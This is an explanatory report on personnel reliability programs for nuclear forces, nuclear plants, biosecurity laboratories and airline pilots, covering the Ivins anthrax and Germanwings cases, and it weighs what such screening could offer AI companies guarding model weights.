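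The Air Force attributed the cheating more to management than to character. Officers needed 90 percent to pass, but commanders treated perfect scores as the way to earn promotion, and many officers who could have passed honestly cheated to get full marks. An interview at entry would not have predicted this, because the pressure came from the job.

A group of airmen who guarded missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming used LSD in 2015 and 2016. According to records obtained by the Associated Press, the Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug. Nobody accused them of taking it on duty. Routine testing would not have caught them, because the military had dropped LSD from its standard drug test in 2006 after finding very few users. Investigators uncovered the drug use after one airman posted a video of himself smoking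 marijuana.

The flat ban on anyone who has ever taken such a drug may have made the silence worse. A certified person who admits to a single dose loses nuclear duties, so the ban penalizes people for being honest. It would be easier to defend if testing could reliably identify those who lie.

After the cheating scandal, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear force, one by Pentagon officials and the other by retired senior officers. The reviewers said the reliability program's focus had shifted from knowing people to passing inspections. Units put their effort into flawless records because inspectors penalized paperwork errors. People in the program felt distrusted and punished, which is a serious defect because the program depends on them to volunteer bad news about themselves.

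The Pentagon issued its current manual two months after Hagel released the findings. It gave commanders clear ownership of the program and barred the services from adding their own requirements. Almost a decade later, the Department of the Air Force was still trying to simplify the process so that officials could decide more efficiently. In its 2024 revision, the department asks commanders to contact headquarters if any part of the process interferes with the mission or with taking care of their people. Paperwork in such programs seems to build up again after it is cut, perhaps because each incident leads to a new rule and nobody gets credit for removing an old one.

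### How private nuclear plants do it

Companies own most American power reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, requires them to run two connected programs. One program, governed by section 73.56 of the agency's regulations, controls who may enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. The companies verify identity and past employment, check credit and criminal history, and arrange a psychological assessment that includes a standardized written test. They repeat some of these checks every few years, and more often for people in the most sensitive jobs. A person who loses access can ask for an impartial review inside the company.

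The fitness-for-duty rules, in Part 26, cover impairment from any cause. According to *Performance Monitoring Program*, by Condon, Mirick and colleagues (2022) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, owners test people for drugs and alcohol before they get access, at random, when someone's behavior gives reason to, after a safety or security event, and during follow-up to confirm that someone has stopped using a substance. Each year the random tests must equal at least half the number of people in the program.

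Drug tests don't detect grief, illness or a failing marriage, so the rules also require behavioral observation. Plant workers learn to notice signs of impairment or unusual changes in one another and must report them. If someone appears impaired, the owner must take them off the job at once, even if no test could identify the cause.

Part 26 also limits working hours for operators, guards and some other staff. They may normally work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. A worker can declare that fatigue has made them unfit, and the employer must then assess them or let them rest. An administrator on a 30-hour shift at an AI company would break the first two limits. Limits like these would be among the cheapest measures for AI companies to copy, and they would not require anyone to disclose private medical information.

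Plant owners report their results to the regulator every year, and they report any breach of the policy by a supervisor or licensed operator within 24 hours. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection guidance, inspectors read samples of the test records, including records of attempts to cheat, and check how the owner decided that someone was fit to return to work. An AI company that checks its own staff has no outside inspector to review its records and decisions.

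### Positive tests and attempts to cheat

Current figures on the plants are harder to find than they should be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance Reports* page lists yearly summaries only up to 2015, and the agency finished that one in November 2017. In those summaries, less than 1 percent of tests were positive or involved a refusal or an attempt to cheat. Owners still file the data, and Condon and colleagues used it to analyze the years 2016 to 2019. They point out that violations by operators, security officers and supervisors are normally so few that a substantial increase might be a warning.

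The best comparison for 2024 comes from Quest Diagnostics (2025), a laboratory company. Among workers in safety-sensitive jobs who are tested under federal rules, 2.3 percent of urine drug tests were positive, compared with 5.6 percent in the general workforce. The federally tested group extends far beyond nuclear plant workers. Its lower rate may reflect who applies for jobs that require testing, as well as the deterrent effect on those who get them.

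The reason for the test made a bigger difference. In the federal group, 1.9 percent of random tests were positive, compared with 12.6 percent of tests that an employer ordered because of someone's behavior or appearance. Observation was therefore more than six times as good as chance at identifying drug users, but about seven in eight of the tests it prompted found none of the drugs on the panel. Some of those workers were presumably ill, exhausted or having a bad day, so a good program needs to offer them something other than an accusation.

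The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) reports that 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to defeat the test. Most people who cheat submit a sample that isn't their own, such as synthetic urine, which they can do because they usually provide urine in private. The agency wants to let owners use saliva for every kind of test, since a collector can watch the whole process. The reported share includes only detected attempts, so the true figure must be higher.

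The penalties favor honesty to some degree. A worker who tests positive for the first time loses access for at least 14 days and cannot return until an expert on substance abuse finds them fit. A worker who tries to subvert the test loses access permanently. Someone who expects to fail is therefore better off taking the test honestly, although a frightened person may not reason this way.

Contractors at nuclear plants test positive for drugs two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. An AI company that screened its engineers closely and its outside data workers lightly might therefore be focusing on the wrong group. The misuse of Anthropic's models by labelling contractors also suggests this, though drug tests would not have prevented that misuse.

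The laboratories make mistakes too. Owners must send their laboratory at least ten disguised samples with known contents every quarter, and the agency says these samples reveal poor performance every year. In some cases, a sample that contained a drug came back clean. Workers who fail a test can have a second laboratory check the result. Very few other forms of personnel screening are checked against known cases. A company that used personality questionnaires or software that flags suspicious behavior could do this by planting such cases and counting how many the system finds.

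### A regulator in retreat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June proposal would loosen parts of the system. It would cut random testing from 50 to 25 percent a year for most plant employees but keep the 50 percent rate for contractors, operators, security staff and supervisors of safety work. Refresher training would take place every two years instead of every year, and plant owners would no longer have to send the agency a yearly report on fatigue. The commission bases the cut in testing on about 35 years of results, in which plant employees consistently tested positive less often than contractors and seldom tried to cheat.

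That argument is reasonable, but the low rates of positive tests came about under the 50 percent testing requirement. If the chance of a random test keeps some people sober, halving it could raise those rates. The agency could check this by publishing the results by job category each year after a change.

The NRC is also cutting back inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency is retiring its separate inspection procedures for fitness for duty and access authorization, and that yearly baseline security inspection will fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. Inspectors will still look closely at a sample of fitness-for-duty work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) accuses the agency of simply trying to save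 reactor owners money, though the paper's objections mainly concern armed attacks. The agency estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

The agency has proposed separate, more flexible rules for new microreactors, which may have tiny crews in remote places. According to the law firm Pillsbury, owners could use hair tests and doorway sensors that passively detect drugs or alcohol, and a positive result would generally lead to a proper test before any penalty. Some owners could design their own program if even a serious operator error could release only a small dose of radiation. The strictness of the program would depend on how much damage a person could do. Just Security proposes graduated vetting for AI labs on the same principle.

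### The Energy Department's program and its appeals

The Department of Energy owns the laboratories and plants that design, build and take apart American nuclear weapons, and contractors run most of them. Until 2004 the department had two overlapping programs for screening workers, one concerned mainly with security and the other with people who do hands-on work on nuclear explosives. That year its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged them. While the programs were separate, an office looking for disloyalty and an office looking for impairment could each have part of the relevant information about the same person.

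Every year a supervisor reviews each participant, a medical team assesses them, a manager evaluates the results, and security officials examine the file. Participants also take unannounced drug and alcohol tests. According to *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024), such programs aim both to prevent harm by insiders and to make sure that people with access to critical assets are reliable and physically and mentally suitable. AI companies have so far concentrated on preventing harm by insiders.

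The appeals process is the most distinctive part of the Energy Department's program. A participant who loses certification can ask the local department manager to reconsider or request a hearing. At a hearing, the participant may bring a lawyer, and an administrative judge from the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is separate from the site, hears witnesses and evidence. The judge makes a recommendation, and a senior official makes the final decision. This is slower and more expensive than the military's internal review, but it lets participants respond to doctors and managers before someone who doesn't supervise either.

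Published decisions also help people whose cases come later. When the office explains why one recovering alcoholic could return and another could not, everyone in the program learns what counts as evidence of recovery. If a company decided each case in private, its employees would have no such record and would have to guess what evidence it would accept.

### What would work at an AI company

The military's way of classifying jobs transfers well to AI training. An administrator who could copy the weights and delete the evidence has both access and technical knowledge in the manual's sense, as does an engineer who can switch off monitoring during a run. A researcher who can only propose changes for others to examine has much less of either. The manual's definition of access also gives companies a reason to redesign the work before they screen anyone, because each task moved under competent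 observation leaves one fewer person to screen.

The two-person rule requires each person to be competent to spot a wrong action by the other, which is harder on an AI training run than in a missile crew. A missile crew follows a fixed checklist, so each officer can see at once when the other departs from it. Engineers on a training run are expected to try new methods, and a reviewer may read every line of a change to the training data without knowing that it will make the model worse at admitting mistakes. The rule therefore suits actions with a clear right and wrong, such as exporting weights, granting access, starting or stopping a run, or disabling a safeguard. It protects much less against a subtle change to an experiment, and not at all against two leaders who are both too optimistic about the same safety result.

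Random tests are also easier to predict in a small group. If only twenty people can reach the weights, they will soon work out the pattern. Plant regulators have faced the same problem with small reactor crews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes that an outside administrator pool workers from several companies and draw names throughout the year, as trucking regulators already do for drivers who work alone. AI companies could do this without sharing technical secrets.

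AI companies lack the military's authority over its personnel. Clinicians may pass a service member's relevant health information to a commander without consent, whereas civilians and contractors have to authorize it. Unlike a soldier, an AI engineer can resign to avoid a medical review, and a rival may hire them the same week. Nuclear plants share access records, so a worker barred from one plant for cheating can't simply move to another. A program at a single AI company would protect that company but send the people who worried it most to companies without one.

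The armed forces could also replace 5,000 certified staff in a year because they had more than 100,000 and a system for training new ones. At the late-1970s rate, a group of twenty administrators would lose somebody roughly every 14 months, and that person might be the only one who understood the storage system. Managers under a deadline would have a strong reason to ignore the smell of alcohol. Training a substitute for each critical job ahead of time would greatly reduce that temptation and make a suspension less shameful for the person who needs one.

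Nuclear programs also assume that someone always ranks above the person under review. In the military, a reviewing official has to screen and certify each certifying official. The chain of review ends with the president, whom nobody certifies. At an AI company it would end with the chief executive, who would probably also be paying for the program.

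## What happened when reliability screening was proposed for biologists?

The closest precedent for screening AI researchers comes from biology. In 2008 the FBI concluded that an Army scientist had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Officials then asked whether every scientist who handled dangerous pathogens should go through a program like the one for nuclear weapons crews. Two expert committees advised against it in 2009. The government kept its FBI background check and, from 2012, added duties for the laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms.

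### The flask and the suspect

In September and October 2001 someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects over the next seven years.

Suspicion first fell on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland in the late 1990s. Many people contacted the FBI about him, and by August 2002 his name was all over the press. Investigators eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the spores they had linked to the anthrax letters. The government paid him almost $6 million, according to *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* (Saathoff, 2023).

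Those spores came from a flask labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had joined the institute in 1980 and worked on the anthrax vaccine, had created and maintained the batch. Prosecutors were preparing to seek his indictment when he killed himself in July 2008. The department closed the case in February 2010 and named him as the only culprit.

### What his doctors knew

Ivins began psychiatric treatment in 1978, two years before the Army hired him, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). During his security clearance in 1980, he signed a form that let officials read his records, including those on his mental health, but nobody read them.

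In 2009 a federal judge asked Gregory Saathoff, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia and longtime FBI consultant, to study Ivins's sealed files, and he assembled the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to do it. The files described Ivins's threats and fantasies about using his expertise to kill people. One psychiatrist called him the most dangerous patient of a long career. A therapist stopped treating him in 2000, the year before the anthrax letters, because she feared he would kill someone.

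Colleagues saw an eccentric, well-liked man who played keyboard at church. In 2003 he received the Pentagon's highest award for civilians. He didn't disclose his mental illness on medical forms (The Washington Times, 2011), so the institute's doctors could learn little about it unless they used the consent he had given.

After the attacks, the FBI had the American Society for Microbiology ask its members, about 40,000 people by Saathoff's account, whether they suspected anyone. The only reply came from a scientist outside the institute who had known Ivins at the University of North Carolina and said he had stalked her and vandalized her property. The FBI didn't pursue her tip until later. Peer reporting had produced many tips about an innocent man and one about the man the FBI came to blame, and investigators had no good way to tell which to believe.

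Ivins himself also told the FBI about his treatment. In a March 2005 interview, he acknowledged that his e-mails mentioned a psychologist and a diagnosis, according to PBS. Agents did not question his mental health providers until July 2008, the *Bend Bulletin* reported. He was still working in the institute's high-containment rooms in March 2008. That month, according to Saathoff, he spilled anthrax, washed his clothes at home and told nobody.

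Ivins needed a doctor's letter to return to those rooms after being removed. He went to his own doctor and more or less dictated it. Saathoff proposes using an independent examiner, because a doctor who has treated someone for years will find it hard to declare that patient unfit.

In its report, released in redacted form in March 2011, the panel concluded that this history should have kept Ivins away from dangerous pathogens. The disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record", according to a passage quoted by Good Morning America. The panel also said the attacks "could have been anticipated", a phrase that KUNC (2011), a public radio station, took from the *Los Angeles Times*.

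### Doubts about his guilt

Ivins never stood trial. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the laboratory evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case before the committee finished. A year later, the committee found that the science alone could not prove Ivins was the mailer, as KUNC also noted. It also found that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder in the letters (quoted in emptywheel, 2011). If the powder did descend from the flask, someone had grown and purified a new batch.

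The department had never relied on genetics alone. It used the flask to narrow the list of suspects, then checked the alibis, notebooks and computers of everyone with access to it. It also pointed to Ivins's unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. Saathoff concedes that this evidence is circumstantial, but says prosecutors had grand jury material the public has not seen.

The psychiatrists' verdict is weaker evidence than it might seem. In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel had inferred Ivins's guilt from his personality. She also pointed out that Saathoff's organization, which had worked with the FBI, was selling the redacted report with Ivins's medical details in it. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) defends the panel on the grounds that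 it did not apply a bioterrorist profile and that none of its members believes one exists.

Hanson's objection still has force. The panel wrote that it started with "no predispositions" about guilt, yet Saathoff said in 2023 that the judge had not asked whether Ivins did it, because scientific evidence had already settled that. It had not settled the question, and people who read a troubled man's file believing he is a murderer will see warning signs throughout it.

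If Ivins was guilty, someone who read his file in 1980 might have saved five lives. Even if he was innocent, his own therapist was afraid of him, according to the file, and he kept access to anthrax for another eight years. The case is good evidence that an employer can have consent to see vital information and never use it. But nobody has counted the scientists with similar files who harmed no one, so the case is weak evidence that a test could pick out the next attacker.

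### The argument of 2009

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on the misuse of biology, published its report on reliability screening in May 2009. By then, the government had already taken most of its advice from other sources. Nobody had briefed the board on what investigators knew about Ivins's reliability. Most of the board's voting members were scientists or physicians, some of whom ran laboratories that a new screening program would have covered.

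NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) considered whether to require a reliability program at every laboratory that holds "select agents", the organisms and toxins that the government lists as severe threats to people, animals or crops. Anyone who holds them must register. Some federal laboratories already ran reliability programs modeled on the nuclear ones, with psychological tests, polygraphs and random drug tests.

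The argument for screening was that someone with authorized access can get past locks and guards, and the government had just accused such a person of mass murder. The board agreed that the danger was real and made a sensible list of what it would want in a scientist: no felony convictions or terrorist ties, no history of misconduct, emotional stability, a good attitude to safety rules, and nothing that would make them vulnerable to coercion.

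The board then looked for ways to measure these qualities and found very little. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to identify someone with malevolent intent. Debt, infidelity or foreign contacts might make a person vulnerable to pressure, but they don't show that the person would give in. Credit checks seemed "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranged from graduate students to tenured professors. Nobody had objective criteria for turning these results into a decision about reliability.

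The board also argued that the program could do harm. Talented young scientists might choose a field with fewer intrusions. Work on dangerous pathogens might leave the universities or the country, and the nation would have fewer vaccines when it needed them. Screening might also isolate the remaining researchers from their colleagues and so raise the risk of an insider attack. These were forecasts about incentives, and the board demanded less evidence for them than for the tests it rejected.

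The board also objected that evidence was missing, but its slides from December 2008 acknowledged how hard it is to know what a reliability program has prevented (NSABB, 2008). Nuclear programs have the same difficulty. The lack of proof was therefore a better reason to try screening in a few places and measure the results than to conclude that it fails. The board did recommend that institutions with their own programs track costs and effects.

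The second committee reached a similar conclusion. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) argues that dangerous scientists are so rare that any imperfect test will flag many safe scientists for each dangerous one. In a small specialty, a laboratory can lose someone it can't replace each time this happens. The committee found that integrity tests, questionnaires about honesty that employers use to predict theft and absenteeism, do predict such behavior, but no study had linked the scores to the kind of harm that matters in national security. Research on terrorists found no more mental illness among them than in the general population, so a clinical test would measure the wrong thing.

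Specialists worry that intrusive checks breed resentment and so create the disgruntled insiders they are supposed to catch. This committee repeated the worry but, unlike the board, acknowledged that clear evidence for it was lacking.

Its main proposal was to watch behavior and help people early. Case studies of spies, attackers and workplace violence suggest that few people act without showing warning signs, and that trained colleagues can often spot them. This is encouraging but less useful than it sounds, because studies that start from known cases leave out people who showed the same signs and did no harm.

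The committee recommended keeping the existing background check and making its appeals process fairer. It also concluded that random drug tests might be appropriate for people with access to the most dangerous agents if the government ever ranked the listed agents by risk. Both committees favored such a ranking.

### What the government adopted

Congress created the background check, called a security risk assessment, after the 2001 attacks. Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drugs and mental health, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law bars people with serious convictions, current users of illegal drugs, people with a dishonorable military discharge, anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, and, unless they are permanent residents, nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

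By 2009 the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or 0.6 percent. The NSABB took a similar figure as a sign that laboratories were screening out unsuitable people before they applied. The National Research Council noted that the low rate could equally mean the check was too lax, since nobody knows how many dangerous people applied. Of 58 people who appealed, 22 won, although the only ground for appeal was a factual error.

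Ivins would probably have passed the check for almost his whole career. Voluntary treatment, even in a hospital, doesn't count against an applicant. Doctors committed Ivins against his will only in July 2008, after he made threats in group therapy, and he died that month.

In 2012 the government ranked its list of select agents and placed extra duties on institutions that hold the most dangerous ones, known as Tier 1. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022) sets out what those institutions must do and what they may add.

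| Stage | Institutions must | Institutions may |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Assess each person's suitability under a written procedure | Interview the person, run credit checks and drug tests, or ask for a health evaluation |
| During access | Take reports from staff about themselves and each other, monitor suitability, and brief staff on insider threats every year | Repeat criminal record checks or arrange a yearly independent evaluation |
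| When a concern arises | Tell the government when they end someone's access, and give the reason | Let people step back temporarily, and hear appeals |

Each institution's "responsible official", an employee with legal duties under the rules, makes the final decision on access. The official weighs the "whole person", so an old arrest need not disqualify an applicant who is open about it. For laboratory heads and other supervisors, the program suggests also reviewing grievance records, exit interviews with former staff and turnover among subordinates. Few of the screening programs for other dangerous jobs cover what it is like to work for the candidate, but a company choosing someone to lead a training run could adopt this check now.

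Saathoff's panel concluded from the Ivins case that screening should include a review of psychiatric records and an examination by an independent doctor, but the rules require neither. They also don't override state laws on employment and privacy, so a step that is routine in one state may be illegal in another. A hearing for someone who fails is optional, although failing can end a career.

Parts of the 2012 system look weak when applied to Ivins. He would have chosen admiring referees and kept quiet about himself, and his colleagues had known him for decades and trusted him. But the system's rules on night work look surprisingly strong. The program asks institutions to decide who needs access at night, and it lists unauthorized work outside normal hours as something colleagues should report. If the department is right about his late nights before each mailing, a supervisor who checked the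 door log and asked a few questions might have achieved more than a psychologist.

### Evidence since 2012

There is little evidence on whether the suitability rules work. The program has revised its guidance three times, in 2013, 2017 and 2022, mostly to correct errors, cut the text to essentials and clarify training. None of the listed changes was a response to a measured result. ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, a web page from the federal health department's preparedness office, still repeats the NSABB's warning that the benefits must outweigh the harm to research. It says that certain facilities have chosen to have full reliability programs, and that these can reduce the insider threat but never remove it.

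Institutions must already tell the government why each person lost access, so it could publish yearly counts by reason. The counts would still miss the system's best successes, because institutions don't have to report a scientist who steps back during a divorce or an illness and then returns. This exemption is deliberate and probably wise, since scientists would be less willing to step back if it went on a federal record.

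### Biologists and AI researchers

Some of the NSABB's strongest arguments don't carry over to AI. Most select agents occur in nature, so a terrorist could dig up anthrax without going near a laboratory, and perfect screening would block only one route to a pathogen. A frontier model's weights exist only where a company has stored them. Copying is a problem in both fields. A scientist can grow a large stock from a sample too small to be missed, and a thief can copy weights without removing anything, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. However, a computer can log every request to read a file, while no freezer logs access to every vial.

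A national program for biologists would have covered thousands of people in universities, many of them students. Screening the small group who can access an AI company's model weights would cost far less. The two-person rule drew little support from biologists at the board's public meeting in April 2009, partly because small laboratories don't have the staff. Engineers at an AI company could follow such a rule by approving one another's requests from separate desks.

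AI researchers can change employers more easily than biologists who work with select agents. A biologist needs federal approval to handle these agents at any registered institution, and the government keeps a record of why a person lost access at a laboratory. AI companies have no such common record. The biologists' rules also let a host laboratory rely on checks done by a visitor's home institution. AI companies could do something similar so that people aren't asked the same questions again when they change jobs.

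The NSABB wanted laboratories to keep welcoming foreign scientists and to check them as rigorously as Americans, though it acknowledged that information about them is harder to get. The law it worked with excludes nationals of only a few countries, not including China. AI companies worry more about spies than laboratories do, so they will give foreign ties more weight. The National Research Council cited a 2008 study of about 170 Americans who had spied since 1947. Fewer than one in five of those who spied before 1990 acted solely from divided loyalties, compared with 57 percent of those who spied afterwards. The later group is very small, but it suggests that credit checks are a poor substitute for questions about relationships.

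Biologists defended a tradition of open, unclassified work in universities. AI companies already keep secrets, restrict access to their buildings and monitor their networks, so their staff would notice less of a change from screening. Both biologists and AI staff may underrate the dangers of their work. In *Remarks of Amy E. Smithson, PhD*, Smithson (2009) told the April meeting that many scientists in the room felt comfortable with lethal pathogens because they knew the safeguards, while the names of the diseases alone frightened policymakers and the public.

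Both committees placed most hope in peer reporting, but it may be harder to establish in AI companies. The NSABB said laboratories must dispel the idea that reporting a colleague is "snitching" and must tell junior staff where to take a concern about someone senior. There must also be safeguards against malicious reports, and people who are reported need help more often than punishment. After OpenAI fired staff over leaks, an engineer there who was worried about a friend's drinking would want to know whether a report would go to a doctor or to the leak investigators.

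## What do pilot medicals show about people who hide illness?

The nuclear programs and the biologists' rules both rely on people to report their own illnesses. Airline pilots have worked under a similar rule for decades, and in surveys of thousands of them, a large share say they don't obey it.

### How a pilot gets a medical certificate

Pilots of American airliners must hold a current medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Part 67 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Medical Standards and Certification*) covers three classes of certificate. Airline captains need the first-class certificate, which has the strictest standards. They must renew it every year until they turn 40 and every six months after that. The second class covers most other paid flying, and the third covers private pilots.

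Before the examination, the pilot fills in a form that asks about past and present illnesses, medicines, and visits to health professionals in the last three years. Lying on the form is a federal crime. An aviation medical examiner, usually a private doctor approved by the FAA, reviews the answers, examines the pilot, and either issues the certificate or sends the case to the agency. The examiner can easily measure eyesight and blood pressure, but has little evidence of depression beyond the pilot's word and manner.

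eCFR's *Mental*, which sets the mental standards for a first-class medical certificate, disqualifies pilots with a history of psychosis, bipolar disorder or severe personality disorder. It also disqualifies pilots for dependence on alcohol or drugs, unless they can show recovery, including at least two years without the substance. The section doesn't name depression, but the Federal Air Surgeon, the FAA's chief doctor, may decide that any other mental condition makes a pilot unsafe.

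Under eCFR's *Special issuance of medical certificates*, the Federal Air Surgeon may let a pilot who fails the medical standards fly for a set period if the pilot shows that this won't endanger the public. Many treated pilots return to flying through special issuance, but the decision is at the surgeon's discretion, and they can't fly while they wait. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification* that the FAA raised its number of medical officers from 52 to 78 after complaints about the backlog.

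The FAA tries to reassure pilots by noting that it ends up denying only about 0.1 percent of applicants who disclose a health problem. Ryan (2026) repeats the figure in *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*. The figure covers all health problems, including common ones like high blood pressure, so it is a poor guide to the chances of a pilot with depression. It also leaves out the months pilots spend grounded, which may be what they fear most.

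Regulators accept some medical risk in pilots. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* describes a common rule of thumb, the "1% rule", under which a pilot's risk of sudden medical incapacity must not exceed 1 percent a year. That is roughly one chance in a million per hour, and on an airliner a second pilot can normally take over. This reasoning works for a heart attack, but not for a pilot who deliberately crashes the plane once the other has left the cockpit.

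### The co-pilot of Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings Airbus left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. Half an hour into the flight, the captain stepped out of the cockpit. Within 30 seconds of the door closing, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100. He kept the door locked for ten minutes while someone pounded on it, and the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone. Nobody could get in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out, when the setting did not affect the plane's path.

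These details come from the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency. Lubitz fell into a severe depression in August 2008, just before he started flight training. He had suicidal thoughts and later took antidepressants. Lufthansa's medical center refused to renew his medical certificate in the spring of 2009 and again in mid-July. Two weeks later, after his psychiatrist had reported a full recovery, it gave him a certificate with a waiver that would become void if the depression returned. In 2010 the FAA first turned him down, then issued him an American certificate based on the same doctors' reports.

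He passed a medical every year after that. The examiners all knew about the waiver, and they judged his mental state by watching him and talking to him. He might also have passed a full psychiatric assessment at the last of these examinations, in July 2014, because as far as anyone can tell he was well that summer. His symptoms returned in December. The system depended on him to report a change between examinations, and he didn't report this one.

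From November 2014, Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz saw at least six doctors, as well as several eye specialists who could find nothing wrong with his eyes. In February 2015 a private physician diagnosed an anxiety disorder. On March 10 the same physician suspected psychosis and referred him for treatment in a psychiatric hospital, while a psychiatrist was prescribing antidepressants and sleeping pills. Doctors signed him off work several times, and he sent some of the notes to Germanwings but withheld three, including one that covered the day of the crash. Pilots and instructors who had flown with him in his last months told investigators that nothing about him had worried them.

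His relatives and private doctors declined to be interviewed, so the investigators could not settle on a diagnosis. Most of the experts they consulted thought the records were consistent with psychotic depression. We also can't know why he kept quiet, and the investigators called fear of losing his license only a "probable" reason.

It does set out what he stood to lose. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay his share of the training costs. If he became permanently unfit to fly in his first five years, an insurance policy would make a single payment of €58,799. After repaying the loan, he would have had less than €18,000 and, at 27, no profession. In December 2014 he complained in an e-mail that the waiver was making it hard to buy better cover. So the airline's doctors had recorded his old illness honestly, and because of that record he stood to lose more money by admitting a new one.

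### Should his doctors have told someone?

Neither the physician nor the psychiatrist told the airline or the authorities about the Germanwings co-pilot's condition. German law protects patient confidentiality and allows exceptions in an emergency, but the BEA found no clear guidelines on when a threat to the public outweighs confidentiality. A call to the airline or the authorities on March 10 would very likely have stopped him from flying.

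The investigators wanted clearer rules, and The Regulatory Review summarized their proposal as requiring doctors to disclose information when a patient might threaten public safety. According to *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety*, a study of fatal accidents in the United States, many countries have laws on a doctor's duty to notify. In the United States, the duty falls more specifically on aviation medical examiners, who depend on what pilots disclose to them.

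However, Lubitz was still going from doctor to doctor, and a pilot who knows that any doctor must report him may see none or lie about his job. A narrow duty to report, limited to serious and immediate danger, would drive fewer pilots away from doctors than a broad one, and it would still have covered a suspected psychosis in a working pilot.

The BEA also looked at French companies outside aviation whose workers do dangerous jobs. Doctors at EDF, which runs the country's nuclear plants, said they were confident that staff reported illness and fatigue. An EDF worker found unfit moves to another post at the same salary. At the national railway, a driver who fails a medical may lose income, and an executive and a doctor there said drivers were rather worried about the examination. These are the impressions of a few people talking about their own employers, and nobody counted hidden illnesses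 at either company. They are consistent, though, with people being more willing to report illness when their income is protected.

### Asking pilots without their names

For years the main evidence on pilots' mental health came from medical examinations and accident files, and depressed pilots have no reason to reveal their illness for either. *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts* (Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of an anonymous web survey conducted in the months after the crash. About half of the 3,485 pilots surveyed completed it, and 1,848 answered nine standard questions about symptoms of depression in the previous two weeks. Of these, 12.6 percent scored above the usual cut-off for depression, and 4.1 percent reported suicidal thoughts. Among those who had flown in the past week, 13.5 percent scored above the cut-off.

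*Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review, found rates of depression among airline pilots ranging from 1.9 to 12.6 percent, and suggested that fear for their careers may explain why anonymous and named studies differ so much. The reviewers thought the highest figure, from Wu's study, was arguably the most accurate and perhaps too low, because severely depressed pilots are less likely to take part. It could also be too high, because a health survey a few months after Germanwings may have attracted pilots who had something to say about the crash, and a questionnaire score isn't a diagnosis. But the figure doesn't look like a fluke, since later surveys with a similar questionnaire found 17.2 percent in Australia and 18.0 percent in Europe, according to *The Association of Sleep Duration and Sleep Quality With Depression and Anxiety*, a study of Chinese commercial pilots.

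Other researchers have asked pilots about concealment directly, since a pilot can be depressed without hiding it. William Hoffman, a physician who studies pilots' health, and his colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots in a study published in 2022. Fifty-six percent said they had avoided health care because they were afraid of losing their medical certificate, and 27 percent said they had withheld or misrepresented something on a health questionnaire. The figures show that concealment is common, but not how many pilots are dangerously ill today, because the pilots chose to take part and "avoided care" could mean one skipped appointment in thirty years. Military aviators also frequently admitted to concealment in another of Hoffman's studies, according to *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a 2026 review.

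*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) anonymously surveyed 1,220 pilots recruited through their union in the autumn of 2022. Of these, 28.3 percent said they would not tell their examiner about a mental health problem for fear of losing their certificate, and 54.0 percent said they would report one under a system that protected their careers. Such protection might persuade many pilots to report, but many others would still stay silent or aren't sure.

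People's survey answers may differ from their behavior. Between 1992 and 1997, an American advisory service for pilots recorded calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised medication, which would have grounded them at the time. The BEA reports that about 60 percent said they would refuse the medication and keep flying, 15 percent planned to take it without telling the FAA, and 25 percent planned to take sick leave and get treated. These pilots were worried enough to call for advice, so they may not be typical.

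Post-mortem tests don't depend on pilots being honest. A 2003 study found traces of common antidepressants in 61 pilots who had died in American civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001. Only seven had ever told the FAA about a disqualifying psychological condition, and only three had reported the medicine. The study is evidence about disclosure, but it doesn't show what caused the accidents.

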